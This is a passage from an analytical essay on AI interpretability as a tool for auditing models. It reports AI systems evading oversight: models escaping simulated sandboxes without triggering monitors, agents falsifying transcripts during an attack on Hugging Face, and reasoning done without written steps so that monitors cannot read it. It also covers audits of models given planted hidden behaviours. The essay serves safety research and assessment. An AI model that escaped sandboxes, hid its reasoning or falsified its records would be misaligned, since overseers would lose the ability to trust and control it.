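Another experiment by Shone and Dunlap gives a rough idea of how much readable parts add. They collected 68 LoRA adapters, small sets of changes that fine-tuning makes to a model. Of these, 58 produced a hidden behaviour and ten were controls. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but refused to say it, and another model talked about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools:

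| What the auditor could use | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| As above, and steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| As above, and readings of individual neurons | 75% |

The last auditor scored 35 percentage points higher than the first. Pushing the model in a direction that nobody had interpreted accounted for 21 of those points, and being able to read neurons accounted for the other 14. The 21 may be too high, because the auditor worked from a folder of material on each model. The prompts in it never mentioned 2027, so the auditor with only outputs had little chance of discovering the behaviour involving Israeli food. A determined tester who could ask the model anything might have scored above 40%. The results also depended on having the original model for comparison, and Opus 5.5 both gave and graded the answers.

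Still, the split fits the other results reasonably well. When developers have labelled examples, as they do for harmful requests, they can train a probe or build a vector, and knowing what the direction means adds little. Reading the directions is more useful when they have no such examples, because the behaviour is hidden or because they want to prevent something that hasn't happened yet. Concept ablation and the neuron audit both address such cases.

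Very little of the gain so far has come from knowing how a model computes something step by step, as in the circuit that gets from Dallas to Austin. The analysis of unlearning came closest. It traced where the answer was disrupted or suppressed, which diagnosed the problem but did not fix it. This counts against the argument that developers need reverse engineering to fix their models, but less so against the argument that they need it to rule out faults, since none of these methods was designed to do that.

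### OpenAI and Goodfire

OpenAI now wants outside help with its models' internals. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, says that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce will evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on publishing their findings and settling disputes.

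OpenAI has also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its systems had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons.

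These talks show that a leading developer thinks the tools might be worth a great deal, but they are not evidence that the tools work. They also give Goodfire a possible conflict of interest as an assessor, since a company that hopes to be bought has a reason not to embarrass the buyer. OpenAI's rules do provide for cooling-off periods and require assessors to disclose such conflicts. Goodfire would provide better evidence for the tools if it published something about OpenAI's models that METR and Apollo Research, which mostly study behaviour, did not find.

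## Whether the methods will keep working on stronger models, and be ready in time

If OpenAI bought Goodfire, it would be buying tools developed on today's models for use on models that don't exist yet. For the purchase to be worthwhile, readings of a model's internals have to stay trustworthy as developers act on them and as the models change. The tools also have to become good enough before people need to rely on them.

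### Interpretability as a test set

Amodei thinks interpretability should work like a test set for alignment, kept apart from the training it is meant to check. Researchers usually hold back some of their data for testing, because a model that trained on the test questions could answer them without having learned anything general.

He concludes from this that when developers train models for release, they should be very hesitant to train directly on what interpretability tools report. He also thinks they should avoid checking the tools too often in one training run and adjusting the training each time, because every check leaks a little information about the test.

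The second rule is easy to underestimate. Suppose a check wrongly clears 10% of deceptive models. Developers scan a deceptive model, change its training and scan again, but none of the changes makes it honest. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes within n scans is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This is 10% for one scan, 41% for five and 88% for 20. The real figure would rise more slowly, because versions of the same model resemble one another.

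The rule therefore limits Amodei's plan to scan a model, fix the problems found, and scan it again. Developers could reserve one detector for a final test. But if the model failed, a company that had spent heavily on it would be tempted to change it and run that detector again.

### Goodfire's case for training on internal signals

Optimisation can make internal signals less informative, and Goodfire doesn't dispute this. It disputes that developers should therefore keep those signals out of training.

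Goodfire argues that developers can't anticipate everything a model will learn from its data. Few people would have guessed that training on insecure code could make a model malicious in general. Reinforcement learning makes prediction harder because the model generates much of the data by acting in an environment, so nobody can read it beforehand. Goodfire compares the current routine of training, testing and starting again to selective breeding, and hopes to offer something closer to genetic engineering. For example, an AI system with a written constitution could look at what each training example would teach a model and decide which lessons to keep.

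Goodfire suggests training with some interpretability tools and testing with others, so that the tests remain an independent check. Training tools run on every example, so they must use little compute, which makes SAEs a good fit. Developers need to test a finished model thoroughly only once, so they could use tools that need more compute, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model at length. Goodfire admits that the tests may still not be fully independent, because many of the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, and training with one might weaken the others. It also calls all such solutions hypothetical for now.

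### What happened when researchers tried it

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes Goodfire's attempt to train Gemma 3 12B to state fewer falsehoods. Probes picked out doubtful claims, the model tried to correct or retract them, and other probes, running on a frozen copy of the original model, determined the reward. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using a large language model with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

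The whole system reduced false claims by 58%, but most of that didn't come from changing the model:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more careful | 35 |
| The corrections fix or retract false claims | 13 |

The original model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no extra training, already achieved a reduction of roughly 30%. The experiment therefore supports monitoring at least as strongly as it supports training on internal signals. The signals did survive this amount of training. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the original, and the monitoring probes still caught 56% of its false claims, with 85% of their alarms correct. Prasad and colleagues say that further optimisation might change this.

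In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers in Zurich and Tübingen used probes as the only source of feedback on behaviour. They trained two models with seven or eight billion weights to be less harmful and one with 14 billion to be more honest. When the probes stayed fixed, the probes' readings improved but the models remained quite harmful. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, the models became much less harmful and more honest, with little loss of general ability. New probes could still detect harmfulness and honesty about as well as before training.

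However, the less harmful models rarely refused requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and called it a "bomb dish". The answer was harmless, but the model may have learned to avoid harmful text without learning to recognise a harmful request.

In both studies, the researchers could check the results without the probes, by looking up a fact or reading an answer. In the second study, this check showed them that the fixed probes had failed. Developers would have no such check on a model that was good at hiding its aims, which is the case Amodei most wants to keep the test for. It seems reasonable to experiment with using internal signals as training feedback for faults that also show up in a model's answers, and to keep detectors for hidden aims out of training. This division is hard to apply to honesty, which belongs in both categories.

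### When a probe stops working

Ordinary training can also affect a probe, even if nobody uses the probe in training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) collects mixed findings on this. In one study, fine-tuning damaged a model's ability to say "I don't know", but a probe fitted to the original model still identified which questions the model could answer. Another study found that a probe refitted after reinforcement learning was as accurate as before, although it now used a different direction. In a third, on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, a refitted probe for cheating in code still worked, but refitted probes for general deception did much worse.

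This is good news for developers who know which fault they are looking for, have examples of it and can refit the probe for each new model. A full diagnostic scan would depend more on general probes, which did badly.

A probe that seems to stop working may never have measured the right thing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses a probe for truth that scored 0.261 after reinforcement learning, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The probe may have been detecting the answer the task called for instead of the true one, so the low score doesn't by itself show that the model had learned to hide what it knew. Researchers often fit such probes on conversations in which the model is supposed to be truthful, so the two answers match. If the question is whether Paris is in France, for example, both are "yes", and the probe could learn to detect either.

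If someone then tells the model to lie, the true answer is still "yes" but the task calls for "no". A probe that had learned to detect the called-for answer would be wrong every time. That would explain a score far below 0.5 better than a loss of information would, since a probe with no information should score about 0.5. Researchers can guard against this by fitting the probe on examples in which the two answers differ. Otherwise they might conclude that a new model is concealing information when the problem is in the data they used to train the probe.

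### Larger models and new designs

SAEs, NLAs and most probes have to be trained again for each new model, so mainly the method carries over. Cammarata reports that neurons are about as readable in mixture-of-experts models as in dense ones, which use all their weights on every token. Cammarata also reports similar results in models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. But larger models need more neurons per token. Across the Gemma 3 family, 100 times the weights requires about 20 times as many neurons. The work of reading a model therefore grows more slowly than the model, at least in that family, but it still grows a great deal.

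Future models may also work differently. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says future models may lack the interpretable internal representations that today's models have. The 25 experts it interviewed disagreed about whether developers will switch to latent reasoning, in which a model reasons entirely in its internal state and writes none of it down. If they do, activations would be almost the only record of that reasoning.

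Long tasks are hard to interpret even with current model designs. An agent makes many partly random choices, so researchers have to consider a huge number of ways the task could have gone, as well as the large volume of activations from the actual run. Goodfire says researchers have done little work on this.

The attack on Hugging Face was a case of this kind. James Henry, a blogger who read both main reports on it, notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed more convincing ones. METR had no access to the main model involved, a research model that OpenAI said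 its own researchers could no longer use either. As far as the reports show, nobody examined that model's internals during the attack or afterwards.

OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running at the time. Henry fairly concludes that this supports monitoring what models write, which is different from reading their internal computations.

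### Hard problems without written steps

Written reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to monitor models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, as potentially far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening.

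AISI tested models on maths problems without letting them write any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The earlier models in the test had only managed problems that would take those students about six minutes. These times measure how hard the problems are, not how long the models took.

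*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on a wider range of tasks and estimated its time horizon at probably 15–40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The change seems to be a by-product of making models better. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues link the ability to reason without written steps to lower perplexity in the base model, the version that exists before developers train it to be an assistant. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers spend huge sums on lowering perplexity, so they are unlikely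 to stop just to keep reasoning visible. Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning shows. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve.

Monitoring what models do can't fully make up for this. AISI tested whether models could break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI calls only DERWENT. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off. The 45% excludes runs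 in which Mythos refused, which were 64% of its total. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there, though the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But in the full report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the weakening has come faster than they anticipated.

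All this increases the need for internal methods but doesn't improve them. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) calls them a "promising backstop" that isn't yet mature enough to make up for what is being lost elsewhere. Companies have started to use simple probes, but the more advanced tools are still experimental. Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that monitoring written reasoning has "no good substitute now", as the technology news site The Stack reported when Astra came out.

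### Five to ten years, or 2027

In April 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within 5–10 years (2030–2035). He also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The FAS memo uses the same gap between reliable interpretability and advanced AI to argue for public funding. It attributes the 5–10 year projection to AI companies in general but cites only Amodei for it.

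Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, which was more ambitious than his forecast. The two are compatible if Anthropic was setting a target rather than predicting, or if its goal covered less advanced models.

As of December 2026, the goal looks very unlikely to be met on time. Even with an NLA, an AI auditor without access to the training data seldom found the single motive planted in a model, and METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods as a whole would detect a higher risk. The interpretability team has shifted away from explaining models completely, but detecting most problems doesn't require a complete explanation, so the shift doesn't mean that Anthropic has given up on the goal. If anything, work that should help within 18 months suits a near deadline.

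The longer forecast is still plausible. Less than two years have passed, and in that time researchers have developed NLAs and found that neurons may be much more readable than they had thought. But if Amodei was right about both dates, the tools will arrive at least three years after the systems they are meant to examine.

### Can AI agents close the gap?

AI agents could help the tools be ready sooner. If they tripled the speed of interpretability research from now on, the 3.3 to 8.3 years left in Amodei's forecast would shrink to between 1.1 and 2.8, and the tools would be ready between early 2028 and late 2029. The extra year or two that he now wants from a slowdown would then cover much of the gap.

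But agents also speed up the work of making models more capable, so they help interpretability catch up only if they speed it up more than they speed up the rest of AI research. If everything goes three times as fast, the models otherwise expected in 2030 will arrive early too, and interpretability methods will be no closer to ready for them.

There are some reasons to think the methods might keep working on stronger models and be ready in time. Many interpretability experiments are quick and don't involve training a large model, and agents can already label circuits for a few cents each. Cammarata wants agents to test explanations on a scale that people couldn't manage, and Goodfire is optimistic about independent testing mostly because of how good it expects such agents to become.

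However, agents are most useful where someone can check their results, as in the experiment that swapped Texas for California. No such experiment can confirm that a model has no hidden aims, so people would have to trust the agents that reported this. Agents may therefore catalogue neurons and circuits long before they produce a reliable test for deception. Companies also decide what their agents work on. Unless they give interpretability a larger share of the agents' effort than it gets of human researchers' effort, faster research alone won't help it catch up with model development.
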